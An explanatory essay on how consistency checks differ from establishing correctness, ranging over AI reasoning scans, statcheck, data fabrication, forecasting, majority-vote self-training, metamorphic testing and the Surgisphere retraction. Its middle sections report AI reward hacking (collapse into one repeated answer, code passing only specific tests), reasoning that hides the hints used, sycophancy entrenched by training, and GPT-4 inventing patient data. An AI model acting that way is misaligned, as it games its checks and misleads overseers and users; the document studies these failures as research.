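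### Whether the reasoning matches the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets a reader check whether the answer follows from it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to run this check on transcripts of AI safety tests. The share of mismatches ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the test.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | gpt-oss-120b |
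|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended moral questions | 1.0% | 0.9% | 10.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions about the stages of AI training | 26.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% |

(The 0.9% fails a GRIM check. Santano lists 100 questions for the moral test, and one mismatch in 100 would be 1.0%, so the number of transcripts must have been different.)

The 26% for Gemini may be too high. Google provides only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the scanner counts reasoning as inconsistent if it is too thin to have led to the answer. A short summary could fail for that reason even if the full reasoning was sound.

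The scanner also misses some mismatches. Santano tested it on 60 labeled transcripts, and most of the faulty ones were edited versions of real transcripts. When it flagged a transcript, it was right 96% of the time, but it found only 71% of the faulty ones. It correctly identified none of the five transcripts whose reasoning argued for incompatible conclusions, although that type is the closest to a plain contradiction.

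An answer can match the model's reasoning and still be wrong, and the scanner doesn't check whether the answer is right. A match also doesn't show how the model reached the answer. In experiments that Santano cites, researchers added hints to the questions, and models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning less than 20% of the time. Their written reasoning could therefore match their answers perfectly and still leave out the hint that led to them.

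In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to assess the risk of bias in clinical trials, using a standard method with 22 questions in five areas. Under the method's fixed rules, the answers determine the rating for each area, and the worst area normally determines the overall rating. The researchers checked the models' judgments against these rules. A model contradicts itself if its rating for an area differs from the one its own answers imply.

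Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It followed the rules about which small questions to answer 98.88% of the time, but its whole chain was consistent in only 45.13% of assessments, because small failures add up over several steps. Its area ratings matched its own answers between 58% and 99% of the time, and multiplying the five rates gives 47%, close to the 45.13% for the whole chain.

Between 32% and 48% of each model's ratings were correct but cited a different passage from the one experts had chosen. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses", which is too harsh for some of them, because two different sentences in a paper can support the same rating. Even when the models cited nearly the same passage as the experts, they gave the wrong rating 19% to 40% of the time.

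## What happens when authors or models learn to pass the checks

The estimates of reach assume that nobody has prepared the paper or the model for the check. But authors can run statcheck on their own manuscripts before submitting them, and engineers can train a model until it stops contradicting itself. Passes then become more common, but whether correct conclusions do too depends on what the authors or the model changed to pass.

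### Journals that screen p-values

Some psychology journals run statcheck on the papers they are considering. Nuijten and Wicherts (2023), in *The effectiveness of implementing statcheck in the peer review process to avoid statistical reporting errors*, compared two of them, Psychological Science and the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology, with two similar journals that did not use it. The comparison covered more than 7,000 articles from before and after statcheck was introduced. Inconsistent p-values and gross mismatches both declined much more steeply at the journals that used statcheck.

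The comparison makes a general improvement in psychology an unlikely explanation. But editors who adopt one safeguard may adopt others at the same time, and the counts include only the kind of error the program flags.

Suppose a manuscript contains Nuijten's example, "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05", and the journal points out that the p-value doesn't match the *t*. The author may go back to the data and discover that she entered a participant twice, or she may find that she mistyped the *t*. She may also change the p-value to .06 without looking any further. The mismatch disappears in all three cases, so we can't tell from a decline in mismatches whether authors are checking their work more carefully or only making the reported numbers agree.

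Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 papers have consequential errors and that 20 of those would fail the check. If authors trace the errors in those 20 papers to their source and fix them, 180 wrong papers remain. If they correct only the printed numbers and the conclusions stay wrong, all 200 remain. Every paper passes in both cases, so a pass no longer helps readers tell sound papers from wrong ones.

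Tidier reporting may still correct a paper's conclusion, because an author who has to report a p-value of .06 can no longer call the result significant at the usual cutoff. To find out whether authors have also become more careful, researchers could check the data behind papers from before and after the change and count errors that statcheck can't detect. If those errors declined too, tidier reporting would not be the whole explanation.

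### Invented data

People who invent data have a strong reason to make it look right. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) asked researchers to make up results for two well-known psychology experiments, then tested whether statistical tests could tell the invented results from real ones.

The first experiment was on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. The team had only summary statistics, from 39 invented studies and 36 genuine ones. Unusually large effects and overly similar standard deviations were both fairly good signs that a study was invented. A test for p-values that were too consistently high did poorly.

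The second experiment used the underlying data from 28 invented and 21 genuine studies of the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a word's ink while ignoring the word. Effect sizes, standard deviations and the relations between variables separated the two groups fairly well or better. Tests of digits, which investigators often use, did no better than guessing.

The team advised against running such tests automatically on large numbers of papers, because invented data may be odd in one respect and ordinary in another. They recommended comparing suspicious data with genuine data on the same topic. That comparison uses an anchor, so it is not a purely internal check.

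Language models have made data much easier to invent. In *Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research*, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare (2023) asked GPT-4 to invent patient data favoring one of two eye operations, and it did. Two specialists who screened the data at the request of the journal *Nature* found that many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex and that eyesight before surgery was unrelated to eyesight afterward.

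Neither problem was visible in the summary table. The example supports those who want to see the records, but it is a single file from a 2023 model, so it doesn't show how often specialists would catch data from a newer model, or from a person who had checked the file before submitting it.

### Making forecasts more consistent

Researchers can measure how an AI model's results on other checks change when it gets better at one. Fluri and colleagues wrote one prompt to make a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and another to make its answers to paraphrased questions agree. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers strongly violated the checks.

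| Check | No special prompt | Prompt for negation | Prompt for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10.9% | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| Paraphrase | 12.5% | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

The negation prompt worked on negation, but violations of the other two checks became more common. The paraphrase prompt didn't even help with paraphrases.

The increases are less certain than the improvement. The paraphrase percentages are consistent with a set of 104 questions, and if that is the size, the rise from 12.5% to 17.3% is only five more failures. The prompted results in the table come from runs without randomness in the model's choice of words. With some randomness, the negation prompt gave a 9.6% failure rate on paraphrases, better than with no prompt. When the older GPT-3.5-turbo received the negation prompt, its violations of Bayes' rule fell from 68.6% to 51.0%. The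 safest conclusion is that improving one kind of consistency doesn't reliably improve another.

Paleka and colleagues tried a more systematic method called ArbitrageForecaster. It prompts a model for forecasts on several related questions, works out the consistent forecasts a trader would use to bet against the model's, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. If the model gives an event and its opposite 60% each, ArbitrageForecaster returns 50%.

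ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model assigns 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster compares each wording with the next, so it returns about 55% for the first and 65% for the second, still ten points apart. Repeating the procedure on its own output brings them closer, but each repetition requires asking the model many more questions.

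The team tested up to four repetitions of the procedure with GPT-4o mini. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the procedure used, especially negation, and correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy improved reliably.

The lack of a gain in accuracy is less surprising given that the correction is guaranteed to help only the two forecasts taken together, and usually only slightly. One forecast can still get worse. If the event in the first example happens, the original 60% was better than the corrected 50%.

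Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure could learn to score well without forecasting better. A model that assigns 50% to every question would pass seven of their ten checks. They still expect it to be hard for a model to stay consistent across a variety of checks without a coherent picture of the world. They suggest using a second model to search for the checks the first is most likely to fail.

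### Rewarding the majority answer

ArbitrageForecaster leaves the model itself unchanged. Other researchers train models to agree with themselves, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. The reward usually depends on an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the key with a vote:

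1. Take a batch of 16 math problems and have the model answer each one 32 times.
2. Find the most common final answer to each problem.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model so that the rewarded responses become more likely.
5. Repeat with new problems. The adjusted model now supplies the votes.

If 18 of the 32 responses to a problem give the correct answer, the vote picks it and training improves the model. If the correct answer is 40 but 20 responses give 36, training makes 36 more common and 40 rarer. The method therefore works at first if the most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer.

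Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that specializes in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on contest problems that it had not trained on. Its accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the three training sets, the vote worked about as well as the answer key.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose as fast as it did with the answer key for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time, because the model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. The reward is based on agreement between the model's answers, so repeating one answer earns the full reward.

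AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Training for more than two passes on one of the easier sets also led to a collapse.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, and it improved for a while but collapsed after about 500 steps. In one of two later responses they print, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar must be dissolved in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both problems, and both responses received the full reward because all the other responses to those problems had the same final answer.

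Rahman and colleagues write that the model answered 0 to every problem, though they show only two cases. Checking whether the reasoning matched the answer would have caught both. But if engineers added that check to the reward, the model might learn to write reasoning that leads to 0.

In the team's main experiments, only models that specialized in mathematics improved under majority voting. Even those experiments used an answer key to select training problems, keeping the ones that each model had solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts.

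Agreement can also stop being useful without a visible collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked how many of a model's answers matched the majority as it trained on contest problems. Agreement rose much faster when training used majority voting than when it used the answer key, and it soon reached its limit. Accuracy stopped improving at about the same time, around step 125.

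### Why exploration can't correct a wrong majority

One possible remedy is to reward the model for trying different answers, which researchers call exploration. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how much exploration is needed and what it can't do.

They start with a model that trains on a single problem with *n* possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another response would agree with it. Exploration pulls all the answers toward equal probability with a strength *c*. Suppose one answer leads with probability *M* and the others are equally likely. The two forces balance when

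*c* = *n*/(*n* − 1) × *M*(1 − *M*).

With ten possible answers, this gives three cases.

| Strength of exploration | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | The leading answer takes over. At 0.05, it ends with about 95% of the probability. |
| Between 0.10 and 0.28 | The start decides. At 0.20, a leader that starts above about 24% grows to about 76%, and one that starts lower sinks back to 10%. |
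| Above 0.28 | All ten answers end up equally likely. |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the leading answer is correct. Hwang and Hwang prove more generally that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their ranking by frequency. For a less common answer to overtake the leader, the two would first have to become equally common. Training would then push both equally, so neither could pull ahead. Such exploration can keep a less common correct answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer the most common one.

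The proof covers average updates on one problem. In practice, random sampling could change the majority answer when two answers are nearly tied, and what a model learns from one problem can change its answers to others. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on unlabeled test problems made the model's majority answers slightly more accurate, so some must have changed from wrong to right. But that improvement came from what the model knew about mathematics, and exploration doesn't supply such knowledge.

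Hwang and Hwang also trained a small math model with a bonus for rare answers, using a standard set of 500 problems. The bonus prevented collapse and made the model more likely to give at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, but less likely to be right on a single attempt. The extra correct answers are useful only if someone can tell them from the wrong ones.

### Ways to delay the collapse

Several other changes make training with votes last longer or work better. Each one still assumes something that the votes can't establish.

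| Change | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy on a few problems with known answers peaks (Shafayat and colleagues) | Kept nearly the best accuracy on other tests | Correct answers to about 174 problems (1% of DAPO) |
| Take the votes once, from the original model, and never update them (Shafayat and colleagues) | Much more stable, with similar accuracy | The original model's majority answers are mostly right |
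| Train on only the easiest third of the problems (Shafayat and colleagues) | No collapse in three passes through the problems | Problems with high agreement are ones the model gets right |
| First train on written-out reasoning (Rahman and colleagues) | A Llama model that had failed now improved | About 43,500 solutions that someone had already checked for correct answers |
| Give less weight to problems on which nearly all the answers agree, and use the model's confidence in the vote (Yang and colleagues) | Average accuracy of 54%, compared with 52% for ordinary voting | The vote is still mostly right |

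The first and fourth changes bring in correct answers from outside the model. Shafayat and colleagues could also choose the easiest third by how often the model was right, which requires an answer key, but choosing by agreement worked as well.

Fixed votes prevent the model from making its target easier, because it cannot change the answers it has to match. But they also preserve every mistake in the original vote. If the majority was wrong on 30 of 100 problems, the model is rewarded for giving those 30 wrong answers until training ends.

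In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, training on the correct answers gave an average accuracy of 79%, far above the 54% from voting. The comparison overstates the benefit of having correct answers, because the researchers tested the model on the same problems it had trained on, but it still shows that training on a vote can fall well short. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), concludes more generally that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

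### Consistent misbehavior

Consistency training can also change how a model treats its users. If a model flatters people only sometimes, training could remove that inconsistency by teaching it to flatter them always or never.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested which of these happens. They trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied one of seven kinds of consistency training and measured the misbehavior again.

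The first kind of misbehavior was reward hacking, in which the models learned tricks such as writing code that passes only the specific tests it will face. The second was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, made the models harmful more broadly. The third was reliance on spurious correlations, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambiance. The fourth was sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user who gives the wrong answer to a math problem.

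Five of the training methods had the model produce new answers and then learn from them. For example, one picked the answer the model was most confident in, and another kept only answers that stayed the same across different formats. The other two used pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a cue that encourages misbehavior, such as a user's wrong answer. They trained the model to respond to both the same way, by matching either its written answers or its activations.

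| Misbehavior | Runs in which it became less common, all seven methods | Average change when matching activations | Average change when matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

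(Africa and Mani report 602 runs in all, but their counts for the four kinds of misbehavior add up to 682. They describe 80 runs of the two paired-prompt methods, while their table of results implies 160, which would account for the difference. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusions.)

Their explanation is that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does reliably. The reward-hacking models used many different tricks, while the sycophantic models nearly always praised the user and agreed. In line with this, a small and a large model's answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, by a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

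Consistency itself may explain little of the improvement. In a control experiment, the researchers trained models on a single answer they had written to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment also became less common in most of these runs, though the average declines were small (7.1 and 0.8 points). Sycophancy barely changed (down 0.7 points), but it rose by 4.2 points when the model learned from its most confident answers and by 7.8 points when it learned from its own revised drafts. Choosing or revising answers therefore seems to have contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

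The result also depended on the model's earlier training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only learned to predict text, but hardly changed in versions that had also learned to follow instructions. Earlier researchers had found that the paired-prompt methods reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that those researchers began with ordinary models, which usually answer a plain prompt honestly, so training taught them to give the same honest answer when the prompt included the cue. The models Africa and Mani trained were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, and training copied those answers too.

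After consistency training, the average score on a test of whether models help with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Someone who measured only reward hacking would have seen an improvement and missed this side effect.

The researchers created all the misbehavior deliberately, so the results may not carry over to faults that arise by themselves. Other language models did much of the grading, and the largest models had only one run per condition. Africa and Mani did not test models that deceive people in pursuit of a goal. They expect such deception to be coherent, like sycophancy, in which case consistency training might strengthen it.

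## What must be added to consistency to establish correctness

In a few areas of computer science, researchers have proved exactly how much a consistency check establishes and what a tester must add before a pass means the program is correct.

### The linearity test

In the early 1990s, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test for programs that compute linear functions. The simplest such functions take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and add up some of them, counting 1 + 1 as 0. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that every linear function from bits to a single bit has this form. For example, a program that adds the first two bits should return 0 for 110 and 1 for 101.

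A function *f* is linear if

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*)

for all inputs *x* and *y*, which we add bit by bit. The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, runs the program on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks the equation. She doesn't need to know any of the correct answers.

Suppose a programmer mistakenly writes a program that adds bits 1 and 3 instead of bits 1 and 2. For 010 and 001 it returns 0 and 1, and for their sum, 011, it returns 1. Since 0 + 1 = 1, it passes the consistency check, and it always will, because adding bits 1 and 3 is also a linear function. But it gives the wrong answer whenever bits 2 and 3 differ, which is the case for half of all inputs.

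Of the 256 functions from three bits to one bit, eight are linear. Checking every pair of inputs for linearity rules out the other 248 but cannot show which of the eight is correct.

With longer inputs, checking every pair is impractical, but checking random pairs works nearly as well. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives the guarantee that if a program differs from every linear function on at least a share *ε* of inputs, each round of the test fails with a probability at least proportional to *ε*. A program that passes many rounds is therefore probably close to some linear function, but that function may be the wrong one.

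### Adding known answers

To find out which linear function the program should compute, the tester needs the correct answers for the inputs that contain a single 1. If the program should add bits 1 and 2, the correct answers for 100, 010 and 001 are 1, 1 and 0. The faulty program returns 0 for 010, so that one known answer is enough to reveal the fault. There are about a million linear functions of 20 bits, but each of these answers halves the number of candidates, so 20 answers leave only one.

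Running the program on those 20 inputs isn't enough, though. A program that takes 20-bit inputs could add bits 1 and 3 except on the two inputs whose only 1 is bit 2 or bit 3, where it returns the correct answers. It would get all 20 known answers right but be wrong on about half of its million inputs. A round of the linearity test would have at most a 1 in 175,000 chance of using one of the exceptions.

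The solution is to check each known answer indirectly. For a known input *e*, the tester picks a random input *r*, runs the program on *e* + *r* and on *r*, and adds the results. If the program computes a linear function, *f*(*r*) appears twice and cancels, which leaves *f*(*e*). Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so the tester rarely picks one of the exceptions. In the example, the indirect check for bit 2 returns 0 instead of 1 for all but four values of *r*, so it misses the fault about once in 262,000 tries.

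Random shifts can also correct a program that is mostly right. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the answer from a shifted query is wrong at most 2% of the time, even for an input on which the program always fails. Taking the majority answer from five shifted queries reduces the error rate to less than 1 in 10,000.

Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how the method extends to ordinary arithmetic. To test a program that finds the remainder after dividing by 7, the tester first checks that remainders add up correctly. A program that doubles the remainder would pass. The tester then checks that increasing the input by 1 increases the remainder by 1 (or takes it from 6 back to 0). The doubling program fails this check because its answer goes up by 2. The second check still compares two outputs, but it uses the tester's independent knowledge that the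 remainder of 1 is 1.

According to Warmbrand, about 6,900 rounds of the addition check and 192 rounds of the add-one check are enough to test a program for modular multiplication with 99% confidence. At that confidence, the tester will fail a program that is wrong on at least 1 in 16 inputs and pass one that is wrong on at most 1 in 864. A program between those limits may pass or fail.

The method also works for problems such as matrix and polynomial multiplication, but it requires an equation that links the answer for any input to the answers for random inputs. Medicine has no such equation linking one drug's effect to the effects of randomly chosen drugs.

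### Checking a single answer

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, wanted a guarantee about the particular answer a user needs, so their program checker tests that answer and can run the program on other inputs to do so. If the program is right on every input, the checker almost always accepts the answer. If the answer is wrong, the checker almost always rejects it. If the answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject it.

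They designed checkers for sorting, the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the rank of a matrix, and several problems about symmetry. Some are simple. Suppose a program claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. Anyone can confirm that 6 divides both numbers. If the program also supplies the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6, the user can see that no larger number divides both, because any number that does must also divide 6.

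A checker can test a program's claim that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, scrambles its labels, and has the program determine whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, scrambled copies of the two are indistinguishable, so the program can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

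Unlike any purely internal check, these checkers catch nearly every wrong answer, because they have an exact definition of a correct one. The network checker also has the result of the coin flip, which the program can't work out if its claim is false.

### How many planted faults the relations find

Most software has no such checker, so engineers use metamorphic testing, as in the minus-sign test for the squaring program. For a route-finding program, they can check that the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. A program that counted stops instead of kilometers would pass this test.

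In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how much such tests miss. They planted 4,733 faults, one at a time, in five Java programs. Computing students with three hours of training wrote 99 valid relations for these programs. The researchers compared the relations with a correct copy of each program, used as an answer key.

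Some faults crash the program, so anyone can notice them without relations or an answer key. The table counts only the additional faults. For example, if crashes reveal 100 faults, the answer key 200 and the relations 190, the relations score 90% because they reveal 90 of the 100 additional faults.

| Program | Planted faults | Relations | Score with all relations | Relations needed for 90%, on average |
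|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nearest neighbors | 698 | 16 | 96% | 5 |
| Simplifying a state machine | 1,660 | 16 | 103% | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 102% | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 118% | 3 |
| Covering a set with few subsets | 258 | 18 | 100% | 6 |

Scores can exceed 100% because the relations and the answer key used partly different inputs. Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 90% by themselves, but 14 scored less than 10%. The relations also exposed three real bugs in the original programs.

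These scores are far above the estimated 2% to 20% reach of arithmetic checks on papers. One reason is that the testers could run each program about 1,000 times, whereas a paper reports one set of results. The students also knew what each program was supposed to do and built that knowledge into their relations. The planted faults were also small changes to correct programs, such as one arithmetic operation in place of another. None of them replaced a whole program with a consistent solution to the wrong problem, the kind of error that relations are most likely to miss.

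Relations did worse on language models. Cho and colleagues also compared their tests with labeled answers. In every 100 tests, the labels showed that the model was wrong in about 36 on average, and a typical relation caught only 10 of those errors, little more than a quarter. It also flagged another 11 tests in which the model's answer to the original text was right. In some of these, the model's answer to the altered text, which had no label, was wrong. The others were false alarms.

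Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, cites Ravi and Coblenz's comparison of two kinds of test in 40 Python projects. Ordinary tests, which usually compare an output with a known answer, found 1,365 of the 1,610 planted faults that either kind detected. Tests that check general rules on random inputs found 467, including 245 that the ordinary tests missed, and each rule found far more faults than a single ordinary test did.

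### Expected values that change with the fault

Canedo's own study shows how a comparison with an expected value can become useless. He tested an air traffic control simulator in which waiting aircraft fly around a racetrack-shaped course. The width of the course should be twice the aircraft's turning radius, and the test allowed a 6% error. When a planted fault lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, the course became 24% narrower. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's function and the same wrong speed.

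When Canedo took the expected value from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught 8 more of the 46 planted faults in that part of the simulator. He also did the reverse, making a sound test's expected value depend on the code, which caused the test to miss 4 of 19 faults. The effect is clear, but its size may differ elsewhere because one person wrote the simulator and its tests and ran the experiment.

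### What disagreement between judges can rule out

Someone who uses AI models to grade answers may want to measure the graders' accuracy without an answer key. In Corrada-Emmanuel's ten-item example, a judge labels four items "a" and six "b", and 35 of the 286 possible evaluations are consistent with those counts.

The judge can't have more than four correct "a" labels or six correct "b" labels, which accounts for part of the reduction and leaves 210 evaluations. The rest comes from the answer key. Suppose someone claims that the key has seven "a" items and that the judge got three "a" labels and one "b" label right. Then the other five "b" labels belong to items that are really "a". The judge can therefore have labeled only two "a" items correctly, not three, so the claim is impossible.

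The judge can have from zero to four correct "a" labels and from zero to six correct "b" labels, which gives 5 × 7 = 35 possibilities. Each possibility determines how many "a" items are in the key. The possibilities include every total score from 0 to 10, so one judge's label counts don't rule out any level of overall accuracy.

A second judge helps only when they disagree with the first. If an item has two possible labels and the judges choose different ones, exactly one judge is right, but if they choose the same label, both may be right or both wrong. The table shows what this implies for ten items.

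| Items on which the judges disagree | Possible total of their two scores, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 20 |
| 2 | 2 to 18 |
| 4 | 4 to 16 |
| 10 | Exactly 10 |

If they disagree on four items, they can't both score more than 8 out of 10.

Corrada-Emmanuel used this idea to build an alarm for judges who fall below a required accuracy. His example has 25 comparisons between two chatbot answers. The researchers who made the test preferred the first answer 5 times, preferred the second 10 times and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first 4 times, preferred the second 18 times and called 3 ties.

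Suppose a user requires both judges to be right on more than two-thirds of the items of each kind. GPT-4 preferred the first answer only four times, so the first answer can actually be better on at most five items. The researchers preferred the second answer ten times, so it can be better on at most 14. GPT-4 declared three ties, so at most four items can be true ties. That makes at most 23 items, but there are 25, so the user can tell without an answer key that at least one judge fell short.

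Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above about 46%, but the counts he prints don't support a threshold that low. If the answer key has 6 items of the first kind, 15 of the second and 4 ties, both judges can be right on at least two-thirds of every kind.

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
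| Researchers right on | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-4 right on | 4 | 15 | 3 |

The counts therefore prove a failure only if the required accuracy is above 67%. (His appendix lists GPT-4's choices one by one, and they add up to 5, 18 and 2 instead. The threshold is still two-thirds.)

The judges can also be much worse than the alarm proves. In the same appendix, human experts set the answer key by vote. The key contains seven ties, and GPT-4 got none of them right.

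### The Surgisphere papers

In May 2020, The Lancet published a study of covid patients that linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs, to a higher risk of death. Offord reports in *Disputed Hydroxychloroquine Study Brings Scrutiny to Surgisphere* that clinical trials around the world stopped as a result. The data supposedly covered more than 90,000 patients on six continents. A small company called Surgisphere had supplied them and would not identify the hospitals.

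Several objections in the *Open letter to MR Mehra, SS Desai, F Ruschitzka, and AN Patel*, which more than 140 scientists and doctors signed, concerned internal consistency. Patients' characteristics varied suspiciously little between continents, and the confidence intervals for Australia were so narrow that they would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper reported. These were good reasons for suspicion, but Mehra and colleagues could have replied that the patients happened to be similar or that they had used an unusual statistical method.

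The comparison with official figures was simpler. The paper reported 73 deaths in five Australian hospitals by April 21, but The Spectator Australia puts covid deaths in the whole country at 71 by that date. Five hospitals cannot have had more deaths than the whole country, so the two figures cannot both be right.

The BMJ reports that Surgisphere blamed the mismatch between its Australian figures and the official count on a hospital in Asia that it had wrongly classified as Australian. This explanation could have been true, so the official count proved that the Australian figures were wrong but not that anyone had made up the data.

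Journalists at The Guardian then checked the data with Australian hospitals. As the statistics blog StatsChat (2020) explains, Australia had few covid patients and most of its people live in a few cities, so a handful of hospitals must have supplied most of the Australian data. The journalists contacted five hospitals in Melbourne and two in Sydney, and all seven denied any involvement, which reclassifying one Asian hospital couldn't explain.

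The Lancet retracted the paper in June 2020, after Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full data. On the same day, the New England Journal of Medicine retracted another paper based on the company's data. The death count and the phone calls showed that readers had no reason to believe this study's answer, but not whether the drugs were harmful.

### What an anchor must satisfy

An anchor must be independent of the source. The Australian government counted deaths without using Surgisphere's database, so an error in the database couldn't change the official count to match. Canedo's simulator test lacked this independence, because the fault changed both the course and its expected width. Checking a paper's figure against a review article that took it from the paper has the same problem, because a match would only show that the figure was copied correctly.

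The anchor must also cover the part of the claim that matters. Before Canedo's study, his simulator had a fault that made an aircraft fly a perfectly shaped racetrack 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle. All the tests passed because they checked the order of the turns but not the aircraft's position. Comparing the Johns Hopkins trial with its enrollment records would have confirmed that 240 patients took part, but not revealed that the two groups were reversed.

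When an anchor does bear on the right part, one outside fact may be enough, and an error that changes everything together can be the easiest kind to catch this way. The swap put every patient in the wrong group, so looking up a single patient in the trial team's separate list would have revealed it. Similarly, checking one known answer exposes a program that adds the wrong bits.

Finally, the source must not be able to predict which facts someone will check. Anyone inventing Australian patients could have looked up the official death count and kept the total below it. It would have been harder to predict which hospitals a journalist would call, or to persuade them all to lie. The random shifts in the linearity test serve the same purpose, because a program can't have correct answers prepared for inputs the tester hasn't chosen yet.

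Auditors of a clinical trial can get some of this protection by choosing patients at random and comparing their records with the hospital's own files. If 5% of the records are false, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the auditors announce the 60 names in advance, a forger can make sure those records are genuine.

Random sampling is much worse at finding rare errors than common ones. If one false record among 1,000 changes the conclusion, a sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including it. A tester can check any single value of a linear function by using its values at randomly shifted inputs, but no equation links one patient's outcome to those of other patients. So if a trial's conclusion depends on 30 deaths, the auditors should check all 30.
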